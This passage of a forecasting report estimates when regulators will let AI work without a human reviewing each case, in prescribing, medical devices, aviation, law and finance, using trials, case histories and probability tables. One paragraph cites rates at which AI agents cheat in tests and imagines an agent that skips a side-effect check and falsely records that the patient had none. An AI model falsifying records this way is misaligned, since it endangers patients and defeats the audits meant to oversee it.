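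Stoecker also found that requiring a doctor's prescription for each patient lowered vaccination by 1.7 points, enough to cancel the gain. Similarly, if a state authorises software but a doctor still has to approve each case, patients may see little benefit, and critics may wrongly conclude that the software doesn't help.

Payment rules can also delay uptake. Wisconsin's nurse practitioners could apply to practise independently from September 2026, but Reynolds (2026) points out in *Wisconsin lets APRNs practice without physicians* that Medicare's billing rules may still require a doctor. Hospitals can also restrict nurses by contract more tightly than the law does. McMichael and Markowitz note that a law may have no practical effect for months while a state board writes rules or sets up an application system. Forecasters who rely on the date in the statute will therefore often predict uptake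 too early.

### What goes with a short wait

Six conditions seem likely to speed up permission. For each, the cases include at least one example that fits and one that doesn't.

| Condition | A case that fits | A case that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator licenses a firm | Automated advisers registered under existing rules | Britain took 28 months to create a new permission for targeted support |
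| Errors are reversible | An e-gate's wrong rejection usually costs minutes | The FDA approved automated insulin in three months, though an overdose can kill |
| Software can refer cases to a person | E-gates send doubtful passengers to an officer | Sedasys took five years, even with an anaesthesia professional on call |
| A statute replaces proof of safety | Texas legalised will-writing software in about five months | Half of 42 states took more than 22 years to free nurse practitioners |
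| Staff are short | British border staffing was falling as passenger numbers grew | Nurse practitioners often work where doctors are scarce, yet 19 states still hadn't freed them in 2022 |
| Professional opposition is weak | No profession had much to lose from automated insulin | All 50 states allowed pharmacists' flu shots, though a third of doctors had reservations about pharmacists vaccinating |

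Eight or ten cases are too few to separate six explanations. Suppose permission came quickly in four of eight cases, and each of the six conditions offered as explanations is present in four of the eight purely by chance. Any one condition would have a 24% chance of appearing in at least three of the four quick cases. If the six conditions are independent, the chance that at least one would do so is about 81%. A forecaster who searches a sample like this for a pattern will therefore probably find one, even if none of the conditions affects how long permission takes.

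The sample supports the claim that legislation varies unusually widely in speed. It was quick when legislators agreed and one of the slowest routes when they didn't. Nebraska's legislature voted unanimously in 2014 to free nurse practitioners from career-long agreements with doctors, but the governor vetoed the bill, and it didn't become law until 2015. Multiplying an average legislative delay by some measure of the software's quality would miss most of what determines how long a law takes.

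Approval also seems to go faster when the regulator already has a category for the product. UpDoc had an earlier insulin program to cite, and automated advisers used the ordinary registration form. The economist Ariel Stern similarly reported in 2017 that the first company with a new kind of high-risk medical device spent 34% longer in FDA review than later entrants, a difference of about seven months. The technology's novelty explained little of the delay, but reviews were shorter once the FDA had published guidelines.

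Professional opposition is more clearly linked to slow adoption than to slow permission. Pilots' unions kept a third person in many cockpits for years after the FAA had approved two-person crews, and anaesthetists' resistance probably contributed to Sedasys's poor sales. The nurse practitioners' long wait suggests that opposition can also delay permission, especially when legislators decide.

### Whether the waits are getting shorter

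Recent cases look quick partly because the slow ones haven't finished. A request made in 2020 can appear among completed permissions today only if it took less than seven years, while one made in 1980 could have taken 40. Comparing completed cases by the decade they began would therefore show waits getting shorter even if approval took as long as ever.

The nurse practitioner data avoid this problem because they include states that have not yet acted. The yearly rate at which the remaining states acted rose about twelvefold between 1998–2002 and 2013–2017, then levelled off. Phillips (2026) argues in *38th Annual APRN Legislative Update* that change is now faster than in previous decades, and counts 23 states that changed their rules for advanced practice nurses in 2025. But many of those changes were small, such as letting nurses sign death certificates. By the AANP's count, only one state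 joined the fully independent group between April 2022 and July 2026. Wisconsin's new law requires two periods of 3,840 hours of practice before a nurse can work alone, the second in collaboration with a doctor or dentist.

For insulin software, the FDA's review of UpDoc in 2025 took about as long as its review of the MiniMed 670G in 2016, but UpDoc could apply sooner because it didn't have to run a clinical trial first. In cases like this, the time saved comes before the capability date, so a forecaster who measures only the permission lag will miss it.

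Permissions tend to widen once a state has granted them. Schmit and Penn counted 85 expansions of pharmacists' vaccination powers between 1971 and 2016 and only three restrictions, and all three states that imposed restrictions later expanded the powers beyond their earlier scope. Among states with an age limit, the average minimum age for patients fell from about 17 in 2005 to about 9 in 2016. Some newer powers are less secure because they depend on a federal emergency measure that expires in 2029. States that want to keep them will have to add them to their own laws, according to Drug Topics' *An update on state level authority on pharmacy immunization*.

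## Testing whether capability or approval is the limit

The length of a past wait for permission doesn't show whether capability or approval caused it. One way to find out is to ask whether permission would have come sooner if the software had been ready a year earlier, and then whether it would have come sooner if the regulator had finished its work a year earlier, with everything else unchanged each time. Capability was the limit if only the earlier software would have moved the date, and approval was the limit if only the faster regulator would have.

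### Steps in series and in parallel

Take software that becomes good enough in 2028. Collecting the evidence takes four years and writing the rules takes three. If officials start on the rules only when the evidence is complete, the times add up:

Permission = 2028 + 4 + 3 = 2035

If officials start early and have the rules ready by 2030, permission comes as soon as both the evidence and the rules are complete:

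Permission = the later of (2028 + 4) and 2030 = 2032

| Change | Permission, in series | Permission, in parallel |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2035 | 2032 |
| Software ready a year earlier | 2034 | 2031 |
| Evidence takes a year less | 2034 | 2031 |
| Rules ready a year earlier | 2034 | 2032 |

If the rules and the evidence are developed in parallel, finishing the rules in 2029 doesn't bring permission forward, because nobody can use them until the evidence is complete in 2032. The rules could slip by two years without delaying permission. But if better software and faster trials together saved three years, the evidence would be complete in 2029 and the rules would become the limit.

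When the dates are uncertain, either the evidence or the rules could turn out to be the limit. Suppose each is equally likely to be complete in 2031, 2032 or 2033, independently of the other. Each averages 2032, but permission needs both, and the later of the two averages about 2032.4. Completing just one of them a year sooner would bring permission forward by only four months on average, while completing both a year sooner would bring it forward by a full year. Assuming that a year's faster progress in AI always brings permission a year closer would therefore overstate its effect threefold in this example.

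Applied to real cases, the test gives varied answers.

| Permission | If the software had been ready a year earlier | If officials had acted a year sooner |
|---|---|---|
| Automated investment advice (US, 2010) | Probably a year earlier | Almost no change, since registration takes weeks |
| E-gates for seven more nationalities (UK, 2019) | No change, since the algorithm dated from 2013 | Up to a year earlier |
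| One pilot in the cruise (Europe, open) | Probably earlier | Probably earlier, since EASA's steps follow one another |
| Renewals without review of each case (Utah, open) | Little change | Little change, unless the state accepts fewer cases |

Utah's pilot is short of patients, so more customers would speed it up more than better software or quicker officials would.

### Who causes the delay while evidence builds up

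In the worked example, someone who had watched the software perform well since 2028 might blame the regulator for the four years before tests met the evidence standard in 2032. The regulator could reply that nobody had yet shown the software to be safe. The regulator has a point under the definition used here, which dates capability from when tests meet the standard, but the regulator also chose that standard. The two sides can agree on every date and still disagree about whether capability or approval was the limit, so it is more useful to ask what would shorten the four years.

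Some evidence takes years to collect because the outcome takes years to appear. More than 100,000 Swedish women joined a trial of AI-supported mammography between April 2021 and December 2022. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the full results in January 2026, nearly five years after the trial began. Interim results had already shown that AI helped find more cancers, according to ecancer, but researchers also wanted to know whether fewer cancers would appear between screenings. Better software could not have shortened that wait. A regulator willing to rely on the detection rate could have decided earlier, with weaker evidence that women benefited.

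Other evidence takes time because it requires many patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model that advised clinical officers, who provide much of Kenya's primary care. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics in 12 weeks. Detecting a modest difference in rare events such as deaths and hospital stays would have required more than 100,000 patients. At the same pace per clinic, enrolling them would take about two and a half years at 16 clinics or three months at 160. The team decided against extending the trial, partly because of the cost. More funding could have shortened the wait more easily than better software or faster regulatory approval.

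Safer software also gets through this stage faster, because every failure adds to the number of cases a company needs. Regulators can shorten the stage by accepting simulated cases or choosing an easier comparison. The FDA hasn't settled whether to compare devices with generalists or specialists, according to DHInsights.

### What recent trials found

Some of the best evidence for AI working alone comes from software that reads medical images. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) reports a Spanish trial with 31,301 women. Normally two radiologists read each mammogram. In the method being tested, AI classed low-risk images as normal by itself, and two radiologists read the rest with its help. This cut the radiologists' workload by 63.6% and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women.

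It also increased the number of women called back for further tests by 14.8%, more than the trial's design allowed. On ordinary digital mammograms, the AI method led to about eight more recalls for each extra cancer found. The researchers applied both methods to every woman, so radiologists still read the images that AI had cleared. The trial gives a good estimate of what partly autonomous screening would do, but it didn't expose anyone to the risk of having their images read only by AI.

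For chest X-rays, *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* found that software could clear an average of 42.3% of images by itself across studies, and that it caught 97.8% of abnormal ones, compared with published figures of 53.6% to 95.5% for radiologists. The share it could clear ranged from 15% to 99.8%, largely because the studies tested such different patients. In a test on hospital patients, most of whom were ill, ChestLink would have cleared only about 8%.

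Evidence about software that talks to patients is much thinner. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), Google's AMIE system interviewed 100 patients before urgent-care appointments in Boston. Its list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases. Reviewers who didn't know whether AMIE or a clinician had written each treatment plan rated AMIE's plans about as safe and appropriate as the clinicians', but rated the clinicians' plans more practical and cost-effective.

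A doctor watched every AMIE conversation live and never had to stop one. By the 3/n rule, the share of conversations that need a doctor to step in could still be as high as 3%. The study excluded emergencies, pregnant patients, mental-health complaints and anyone with more than one main problem. It ran from April to November 2025, and recruitment was so slow that the team doubled its payments to patients. It used Gemini 2.5, which Google has since replaced with Gemini 4, so a regulator would have to decide how much of the result still applies. Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* describes a larger study with the healthcare provider Included Health, which should give stronger evidence.

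Language models look better when they work from records that clinicians have already written. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model diagnosed real emergency patients more accurately than attending physicians did, but that none of the researchers thinks the result supports replacing doctors. Epocrates' *AI excels in virtual urgent care decision support* (2025) summarizes a study of 461 online visits in which reviewers rated the AI's advice optimal in 77.1% of cases and the doctors' final decisions optimal in 67.1%.

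The Kenyan trial measured patient outcomes, and its results were less impressive. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had AI help and 2.0% of the others. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that AI help cut the odds of failure by 23%, but the margin of error ran from a 45% cut to an 8% increase. Clinicians with AI help wrote better notes and treatment plans. The trial can't show how the model would perform alone, because a clinician made every decision.

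AI results in law depend heavily on how strictly examiners mark the answers. In 2025, the testing company Vals AI gave 210 research questions to AI tools and to lawyers, and found the AI tools more accurate (Legal Tech Monitor, 2025). The company's stricter test a year later, *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026), gave 13 models 413 questions and passed an answer only if it met every requirement and its sources checked out. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, passed on 42.9% of the questions.

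That score is not as bad as it looks. If an answer has eight independent requirements and a model meets each one 90% of the time, it will meet all eight only 43% of the time. Newer models may also do better. But all-or-nothing marking is closer to what autonomous use requires, because a client without a lawyer can't tell which part of the advice is wrong.

Lawyers also make many mistakes. In *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), lawyers correctly predicted a hidden contract term nearly 60% of the time, while the top models were right every time on one of the contracts. LeoDex's *Stanford Study* reports that AI answers won 75% of blind comparisons with answers from 16 law professors. Reviewers flagged 3.5% of the AI answers as potentially harmful, compared with 12.1% of the professors' answers.

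Chatbots are weaker on recent changes in the law. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), three chatbots correctly answered 80–100% of questions on basic contract law, but only 50–70% of those on India's 2018 amendments and related cases. Only ten questions were about the amendments, so the exact scores mean little. An autonomous service would still need a way to notice that the law had changed.

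Financial advice has no comparable capability date, because regulators never set a pass mark for it.

### Average skill and reliability

A program can outperform the average professional and still be unfit to work alone, because it also has to recognise cases it can't handle and stay within its instructions.

Leading models differ widely in how often they guess. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the factual questions it couldn't answer correctly. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) reported rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

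Imagine two programs that each answer 90% of cases correctly. In the other 10%, they either guess wrongly or refer the case. If the first guesses in 59% of those cases and the second in 4%, they give wrong answers in 5.9% and 0.4% of all cases, respectively. The first makes about 15 times as many errors, although both are right equally often. The rates may be different for patients' cases, but the gap is wide enough that a regulator should measure guessing separately from accuracy.

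Clinical tests have found a similar weakness. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,000 simulated consultations about headaches. When the simulated patients gave only 20% of the relevant information, a model recognised that it couldn't yet decide in 13.8% of cases, up from 5.2% with a full history. A model that doesn't detect missing information won't refer the patient. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) suggests that models are also unreliable at revising their opinions as a patient's evidence changes.

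Autonomous software can perform much better if it refers uncertain cases to a person. Sivanathan and colleagues discuss an autonomous primary-care service whose leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 96.3% of cases where the software was confident and 87.0% where it wasn't. They rightly point out that the study had already excluded patients with several problems or no clear diagnosis. But a safe autonomous service would also need to filter out cases where the software's answers are weaker, and someone would have to see the patients it turns away.

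An AI system can score well on average and still frequently give harmful advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports on doctors' review of 1,469 records from an earlier version of the Kenyan system. They found that 99% of its advice on managing patients followed local guidelines, but 115 cases (7.8%) contained an actively harmful recommendation. The software fully removed a risk from the clinician's original notes in about as many cases (118). Follow-up found no patient who had been harmed by the harmful recommendations.

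Staying within instructions is a separate problem. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026) records how often AI agents cheat across 25 test scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least but guessed more than the other models listed above, so a single reliability score would be misleading. An agent renewing prescriptions might cheat by skipping the question about side effects and recording that the patient had none, and a doctor auditing the record would see nothing wrong.

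### Four views of what sets the pace

In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues that the FDA's rules will shape whether companies can invest in and sell generative AI medical devices. It warns that a framework badly calibrated "in either direction" could delay patients' access, so it isn't simply asking for weaker rules.

This view fits general-purpose devices well, because the FDA still has to settle its evidence standard for them and consider more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Some lawyers also question the FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work (Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*), and a court case over that authority could add another step to the sequence. But the argument is much weaker for narrow products, because the FDA cleared UpDoc's insulin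 software in 85 days without any new guidance.

Sivanathan and colleagues think the obstacle is how the software behaves when patients leave things out, along with the lack of tests that would reveal this behaviour. They cite a review of 4,609 studies of language models in medicine, only 19 of which were prospective randomised trials using real-world data. Several of the researchers work at a start-up, Atman Labs, though they declare no conflict of interest. UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* also treats performance in real-world triage as the decisive test for software that diagnoses patients directly.

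They make a strong case about software that must diagnose a new patient. A regulator that permitted this today would lack good evidence for doing so. The case is weaker for renewing an unchanged prescription, where someone has already made the diagnosis. The problem may also be easier to fix than it sounds. In a randomised study of 13,917 people, which Sivanathan and colleagues also cite, software that interviewed patients systematically before diagnosing them did better than software that let the patient lead.

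*The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of medical AI agents, concludes that no current system is fully autonomous, meaning that none runs a whole clinical workflow, from checking an image to booking the next appointment. IDx-DR makes only one narrow decision, but that counts as autonomous use by the definition used here.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will take decades to spread through the economy, partly because organisations change slowly. The Kenyan trial offers some support for this. The AI appeared automatically in the clinicians' records system and cost about four cents a patient. Yet in 1,000 cases where it raised a serious alert, clinicians followed its advice fully in only 19.5% and partly in 57.3%. Reviewers thought 92% of the advice was mostly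 or entirely safe and appropriate.

That evidence is about people taking advice, which autonomous software doesn't depend on. A clinic manager could adopt an autonomous service with a single decision. The slow-diffusion argument is also mainly about the lag in uptake, and permission can come long before routine use. But slow uptake can also delay permission, because a pilot with few users collects evidence slowly.

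People can ask a chatbot about a rash or a lawsuit without waiting for regulators to approve it. Mills has raised this as a concern for financial advice in Britain. If enough people rely on advice from chatbots, the date when regulators let AI practice autonomously could matter much less.

Results so far are mixed. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people medical scenarios to assess. Chatbots working alone identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of scenarios, but people using the same chatbots did so in less than 34.5%, no better than a group without AI. The chatbots, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3, are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions.

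Consumers can get around limits on advice much more easily than limits on acts that need someone else's cooperation. Someone can follow a chatbot's legal advice the same day. But if a chatbot recommends a blood-pressure drug, a pharmacist still won't supply it without a valid prescription, and an airline can't take a pilot off a flight just because passengers trust the autopilot. Consumer use is therefore likely to matter most in law and finance, and least in aviation.

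### Who answers for errors, and who pays

A company with regulatory approval may still be unable to sell its product if nobody will accept the liability. Vaidya reports that doctors' and hospitals' groups want developers to be responsible. Developers can reply that they don't control how a clinic sets up the software or whether anyone acts on its warnings.

*Algorithmic Authority & the Clinical Standard of Care* (Aiersilan, 2026) describes how a court might hold a doctor liable either for following bad AI advice or for failing to use a good AI tool. It proposes treating the doctor and the software as one responsible unit. That could work when a doctor reviews each case, but with autonomous use no doctor makes the decision, so responsibility has to fall on the developer, the clinic or whoever's name is on the prescription.

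The Kenyan records weaken the argument for leaving liability with clinicians alone. Of the 115 harmful recommendations, 67 ended up in the clinicians' final notes. If trained people miss more than half of the software's harmful suggestions, making them legally responsible won't by itself keep patients safe. Developers can fix a fault for every clinic at once, and liability would give them more reason to do so. Hospitals might then adopt the software sooner, but start-ups might not find affordable insurance.

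Matching the average doctor may not protect a developer in court. Average doctors make mistakes, and an injured patient will ask whether the treatment was reasonable in that case. DHInsights notes that it is unclear how the FDA's proposed comparison with a typical clinician would fit with liability law.

Insurers face much the same problem with rare harm as regulators do. Doctronic charges $4 for a renewal. If one renewal in 10,000 led to a hypothetical $500,000 payout, the expected cost would be $50 per renewal. At one in a million, it would be 50 cents. A record of 10,000 renewals without harm would be unsurprising at either rate, so an insurer couldn't use it to decide which price to charge. Insurers can cap claims or pool risks, but even if a state permitted the service, they would still need more cases to set a price.

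The cost of human review also matters. If a doctor costs $120 an hour and spends two minutes on each renewal, checking every case uses up the whole $4 fee. Auditing 5–10% of renewals would cost an average of 20 to 40 cents per renewal. A company may therefore lose money until it can audit only a sample, and it needs enough cash to last through the evidence stage.

After that, someone has to pay for the service, which was a problem for both IDx-DR and Sedasys. The American Medical Association supports payment for AI systems that improve patients' experience of care, among other goals, so doctors' groups don't oppose payment in principle. They may object more when the payment replaces a doctor's fee. Payment also affects how soon software still seeking permission can produce evidence, because patients would probably use a pilot more if insurance covered it.

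## Turning the evidence into dated forecasts

Software, evidence, rules, insurance and payment can each delay a permission, so a forecaster has to estimate them separately before combining the estimates into a date.

### The procedure

1. Write a question that a stranger could settle from public documents. Name the act, the place, the degree of review and the document that will decide the answer.
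2. List every permission the software needs, including those that no regulator grants, such as insurance.
3. Estimate, as ranges, when the software will be good enough to enter the decisive tests, how long the tests will take, and when the rules will be ready. The capability date is when the software passes the tests.
4. Decide whether officials will wait for the evidence before writing the rules (series) or write them in the meantime (parallel).
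5. Combine the ranges, instead of adding up the best guesses.
6. Compare the result with how long similar permissions took.
7. Adjust for whatever the calculation leaves out, usually by widening the range.

Careless wording can spoil a forecast. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the FDA have authorized a medical device that incorporates LLM-based functionality* had a deadline of 31 March 2026. Forecasters put the chance at 1%, and the question resolved as "no". But the FDA had cleared UpDoc's insulin software in December 2025, and six months later the company announced that its cleared product used language models. The law firm Steptoe treats these as the same product. The FDA's public summary mentions no language model, so someone settling the question from official documents had little reason to answer "yes". The forecasters scored well, but the FDA may have authorized such a device before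 the deadline.

Permissions are also easy to miss. Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals* points out that a pharmacy in another state may not know whether it can honour a renewal issued by software in Utah. Utah also would not approve Doctronic's pilot until the company had malpractice insurance, which it bought on the Lloyd's market in London.

### A worked forecast

One question to forecast is when the FDA will first authorise a device in which a generative model chooses a change to a patient's drug or dose that takes effect without a clinician's review. A device still counts if fixed rules can block a bad choice, but not if they make the choice. The FDA's decision summary determines whether a device qualifies.

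This wording excludes UpDoc's insulin software. It may also exclude some of the heart-failure agents in ADVOCATE, the federal programme most likely to produce such a device. ARPA-H says Atman Health's agent is built on a "clinical decision engine", which may choose the treatment itself. UpDoc's new agent could qualify, because its rules check actions that the conversational software proposes.

The table gives three values for each uncertain step. All dates mean the middle of the year.

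| Step | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software is good enough for the decisive tests | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 |
| Time to collect the evidence | 1 year | 2 years | 4 years |
| FDA's evidence standard is ready | 2028 | 2029 | 2031 |

The fast values for software and evidence follow ARPA-H's official schedule. Its call for bids, *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026), gives companies 12 months to develop agents that match cardiologists on synthetic patients, then another 12 months to match them on simulated patients and prepare an FDA application.

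The programme's large randomised studies begin only after that application is due, and they run for 15 months. If the FDA wants their results first, the evidence will take more than two years. The FDA has good reason to wait, because an agent can advance with any serious error rate below 3%. If that rate applied to each medication change, 10,000 changes a month could include almost 300 serious errors. The slow value allows for a larger trial or a failed first product.

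The fast date, 2028, assumes that the FDA agrees a standard with the companies while they build their agents. The middle date assumes that it finalises its guidance around 2029, and the slow date assumes that it needs new legal powers. Lenz thinks the FDA's ideas for testing before sale fit its existing processes, so it is reasonable to assume that at least the tests could be agreed while the agents are being built.

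Once the evidence and the standard are both ready, allow a year for review. The FDA's target for a new kind of device is 150 days of its own time. According to Innolitics' *MDUFA VI vs. MDUFA V*, a comparison of the agency's funding agreements with industry, the current goal is to meet that target for 70% of requests, rising to 90% under the next agreement. The rest of the year allows for the company's time answering questions. The calculation is then:

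Permission = the later of (software date + evidence time) and the standard's date, plus 1 year

If every step takes its middle value, the evidence is complete in 2030, after the standard, and permission comes in 2031. Including the fast and slow values gives 27 combinations, which are equally likely if each step's three values are equally likely and the steps are independent. A reader can list the combinations by hand or sample them by rolling a die for each step (1–2 is fast, 3–4 middle and 5–6 slow).

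| Year of authorisation | Combinations | Share authorised by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 1 | 4% |
| 2030 | 5 | 22% |
| 2031 | 2 | 30% |
| 2032 | 10 | 67% |
| 2033 | 6 | 89% |
| 2035 | 3 | 100% |

The median is 2032, a year later than the middle values suggest, because permission comes only once both the evidence and the standard are finished. The evidence is finished last in 17 of the 27 combinations and the standard in five, with ties in the other five, so evidence is more likely to be the limit. If the software were ready a year sooner, permission would come about seven and a half months earlier on average. If the FDA started on its standard only after seeing the evidence, and took one, two or four years to finish it, the median would be 2034.

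Past cases suggest the result is plausible but perhaps a little early. Innolitics traces UpDoc's insulin software to a Stanford trial that began in March 2021, four years and nine months before clearance, although the FDA's review took only 85 days. The worked example has a similar gap of about five years between the earliest date for good software and the median date for permission. But the eight earlier requests had a median wait of 2.5 years from request to permission. Replacing the example's one year for review with 2.5 years would move the median date for permission to the end of 2033.

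The calculation also assumes that someone will build such a device. Companies may prefer to use fixed rules to set the dose, since that makes approval easier. But AI is improving quickly, and a company outside ADVOCATE could apply first. These roughly cancel out, so the median can stay at 2032, but the range should be much wider than the table implies. A reasonable 80% range is 2030 to 2040, with a 10% chance each of an earlier or later date.

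### Six forecasts

The other five estimates rest on shorter calculations and more judgment.

| Event | Median | 80% range | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA authorises a generative system that adjusts medication without review of each case | 2032 | 2030–2040 | Evidence |
| Ten US states allow AI to renew prescriptions without review of each case | 2034 | 2030–2048 | Approval by each state |
| One pilot in the cruise on large airliners | 2039 | 2034–2052 | Proof of equivalent safety, then new rules |
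| Scheduled passenger flights on large airliners with no pilot aboard | 2055 | 2042–2090 | Proof of safety |
| A US state generally allows AI legal advice without a lawyer's supervision | 2032 | 2028–2045 | Approval by legislators or courts |
| Full financial planning by AI with no licensed person checking each plan | 2028 | 2027–2033 | Capability and liability |

This forecast is for the year when software can lawfully send prescription renewals to pharmacies in **ten states**, with clinicians checking only a sample. States that allow this only in a regulatory sandbox count. If Utah allows it in 2028, nine of the other 49 states would have to follow. If 5.9% of the remaining states did so each year, the fastest rate seen for nurse practitioners' independence, the total would reach ten in about 2031. At 2.6% a year it would reach ten in about 2036, and at 1% in about 2048.

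The median is slightly earlier than the middle date because some states could act without a new law. Arizona and Texas have sandboxes, and Hooper Lundy, a health-care law firm, also lists Delaware. According to PYMNTS's *States Move to License AI Doctors as the FDA Steps Back*, lawmakers in Idaho and Iowa had also advanced bills to license autonomous AI providers by July 2026.

A sandbox does not guarantee permission, however. Hooper Lundy (2026) expects that other sandbox states may see disputes like the one between Utah's AI office and its medical board. Arizona's other rules make it look less promising than its sandbox alone would. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Arizona is one of only two states that limit pharmacists' emergency refills to declared emergencies. Holland & Knight (2026) cites Arizona and Maine as examples of states that in 2026 put new limits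 or disclosure duties on health-care providers' use of AI.

**One pilot during cruise.** This forecast is for when the FAA, EASA or China's regulator will first let an airline leave one pilot alone at the controls of a large airliner while the other rests elsewhere. Naps in the cockpit under today's rules don't count. If EASA certifies a suitable new cockpit in 2032, airlines then fly it with two pilots for three years, and tests and rule changes take another four, permission would come in 2039. These steps happen one after another, so a delay at any step pushes back all the later ones. The range therefore extends further after the median than before it.

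**No pilot aboard.** Single-pilot flight would already require most of the technology. The remaining problem is replacing the pilot's judgment in situations nobody foresaw, and regulators have no established way to test that. The median date is about 16 years after the one for one-pilot cruise, to leave time for single-pilot flights, new aircraft and experience with cargo. Uniting Aviation's *The future of flight* reports that James Albaugh, who ran Boeing's airliner business, said in 2011 that pilotless airliners would come, first as freighters. Freighters could plausibly fly without a pilot a decade before passenger aircraft do.

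**Legal advice.** The forecast requires a statute, court rule or official policy that lets software give individual advice in most areas of law without a lawyer's supervision. A sandbox or an exemption for document templates isn't enough. Only one state has to act, so even a small chance in each one adds up. If each state has a 0.2% chance of acting each year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one acts is 9.5% in the first year and reaches 50% within about seven years. At 0.5% per state, it reaches 50% in less than three years. Software quality matters less here, because legislators can permit a product without setting a test for it.

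**Financial planning.** For this forecast to come true, a registered American firm would have to say publicly that its software completes plans covering saving, retirement, tax and insurance without a licensed person checking each one. Registration already permits automated investment advice, so the firm may need no new permission for most of this work. It would need to trust the software enough to accept responsibility for bad plans. The forecast requires a public statement because a firm may already have stopped checking each plan without announcing it.

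### Published forecasts

The best-known forecasting platforms mostly ask different questions, so their dates aren't directly comparable with those in the table. Metaculus' *When will AI independently prescribe the majority of medication in the U.S.?* has a median of November 2046, from 26 forecasters, which is 14 years after the table's median for FDA authorisation. The two dates are consistent, because prescribing a majority of medication would require permission for many drugs in many states, followed by years of adoption.

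Metaculus' forecasters also give a 2.5% chance that commercial passengers will routinely fly in pilotless planes by 2030 (*Longbets series*, 2020). That question could include small air taxis like EHang's, which China has already certified. For large airliners alone, the chance should be well below 1%.

A small prediction market, Manifold's *When will a medical AI bot be authorized*, gives a 15% chance that a major health regulator will authorise independent AI diagnosis before 2028, and a 53% chance that this will happen only after 2032. In 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR to detect diabetic eye disease without a doctor, so the event has already happened unless "medical AI bot" means something broader. The traders presumably had a general diagnostician in mind, but the question doesn't require one.

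In October 2026 the medical futurist Bertalan Mesko asked his LinkedIn followers when the FDA might let AI prescribe without human intervention. Of the 348 people who answered, 36% said never and 34% said within two to five years (Mesko, 2026, *What Would It Take For AI To Prescribe Medications Without Human Supervision?*). A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about five percentage points, but these respondents followed a particular writer and chose to vote, so the true error could be much larger. The question also didn't say which drugs counted, so people who agreed about the future could still vote differently if one was thinking of acne cream and another of chemotherapy. Mesko expects narrow uses in the coming years and thinks broad prescribing may be a decade away.

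Surveys of professionals are usually better evidence of what people will accept than of when it will happen. LaRocco and colleagues, for example, asked American prescribers which autonomous tasks they supported but did not ask when they expected regulators to allow them.

Official targets and company forecasts tend to be early because they are based on everything going to plan. ADVOCATE's 39-month schedule implies authorisation by about September 2029, which happens in only one of the 27 combinations. Appalach-AI's *Utah Lets AI Renew Prescriptions*, a weak source, reports that Doctronic's leaders expected roughly a dozen states to approve programmes like Utah's during 2026. With less than a month of the year left, Utah still seems to be the only state that has approved one.

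In an older example from aviation, *Jerome Bouchard and Nicolas Baggioni on Single Pilot Commercial Flights* (2017) said passengers might start seeing planes with one pilot within three to five years, mainly because airlines wanted to cut costs. That period ended in October 2022. A month later, Fortune (2022) still described one-pilot flights as a plan that had to be shown to be as safe as flying with two.

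*The Single Pilot Commercial Aircraft* (2021), a paper from the British aerospace research body ATI, also treated economics, demand and a pilot shortage as stronger drivers than technology. In its roadmap, the institute expected single-pilot freighters by the end of the 2020s and single-pilot airliners around 2035. Cost and staffing explain why airlines want smaller crews, but they don't make it easier to prove that smaller crews are safe.

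### What should change the estimates

For the FDA forecast, a reader can change the inputs and run the 27 combinations again. The changes for the other events are judgments.

| Sign | Forecast | Change |
|---|---|---|
| FDA's standard is ready by mid-2028 | FDA authorisation | Median unchanged; chance by 2030 rises from 22% to 33% |
| The standard is ready by mid-2028 and requires only a year of evidence | FDA authorisation | 2 years earlier |
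| No company applies by mid-2028 | FDA authorisation | Median unchanged; chance by 2030 falls to 17% |
| Utah reaches 10,000 renewals under sampled audit with no known serious harm | Ten states | 1 year earlier |
| FDA orders a state pilot to stop | Ten states | 4 years later |
| EASA certifies a cockpit that detects incapacitation before 2031 | One pilot in the cruise | 2 years earlier |
| A court rules that OpenAI practised law without a licence | AI legal advice | Median unchanged, but a wider range |
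| SEC penalises a firm for harmful AI-written plans | Financial planning | 1 year later |

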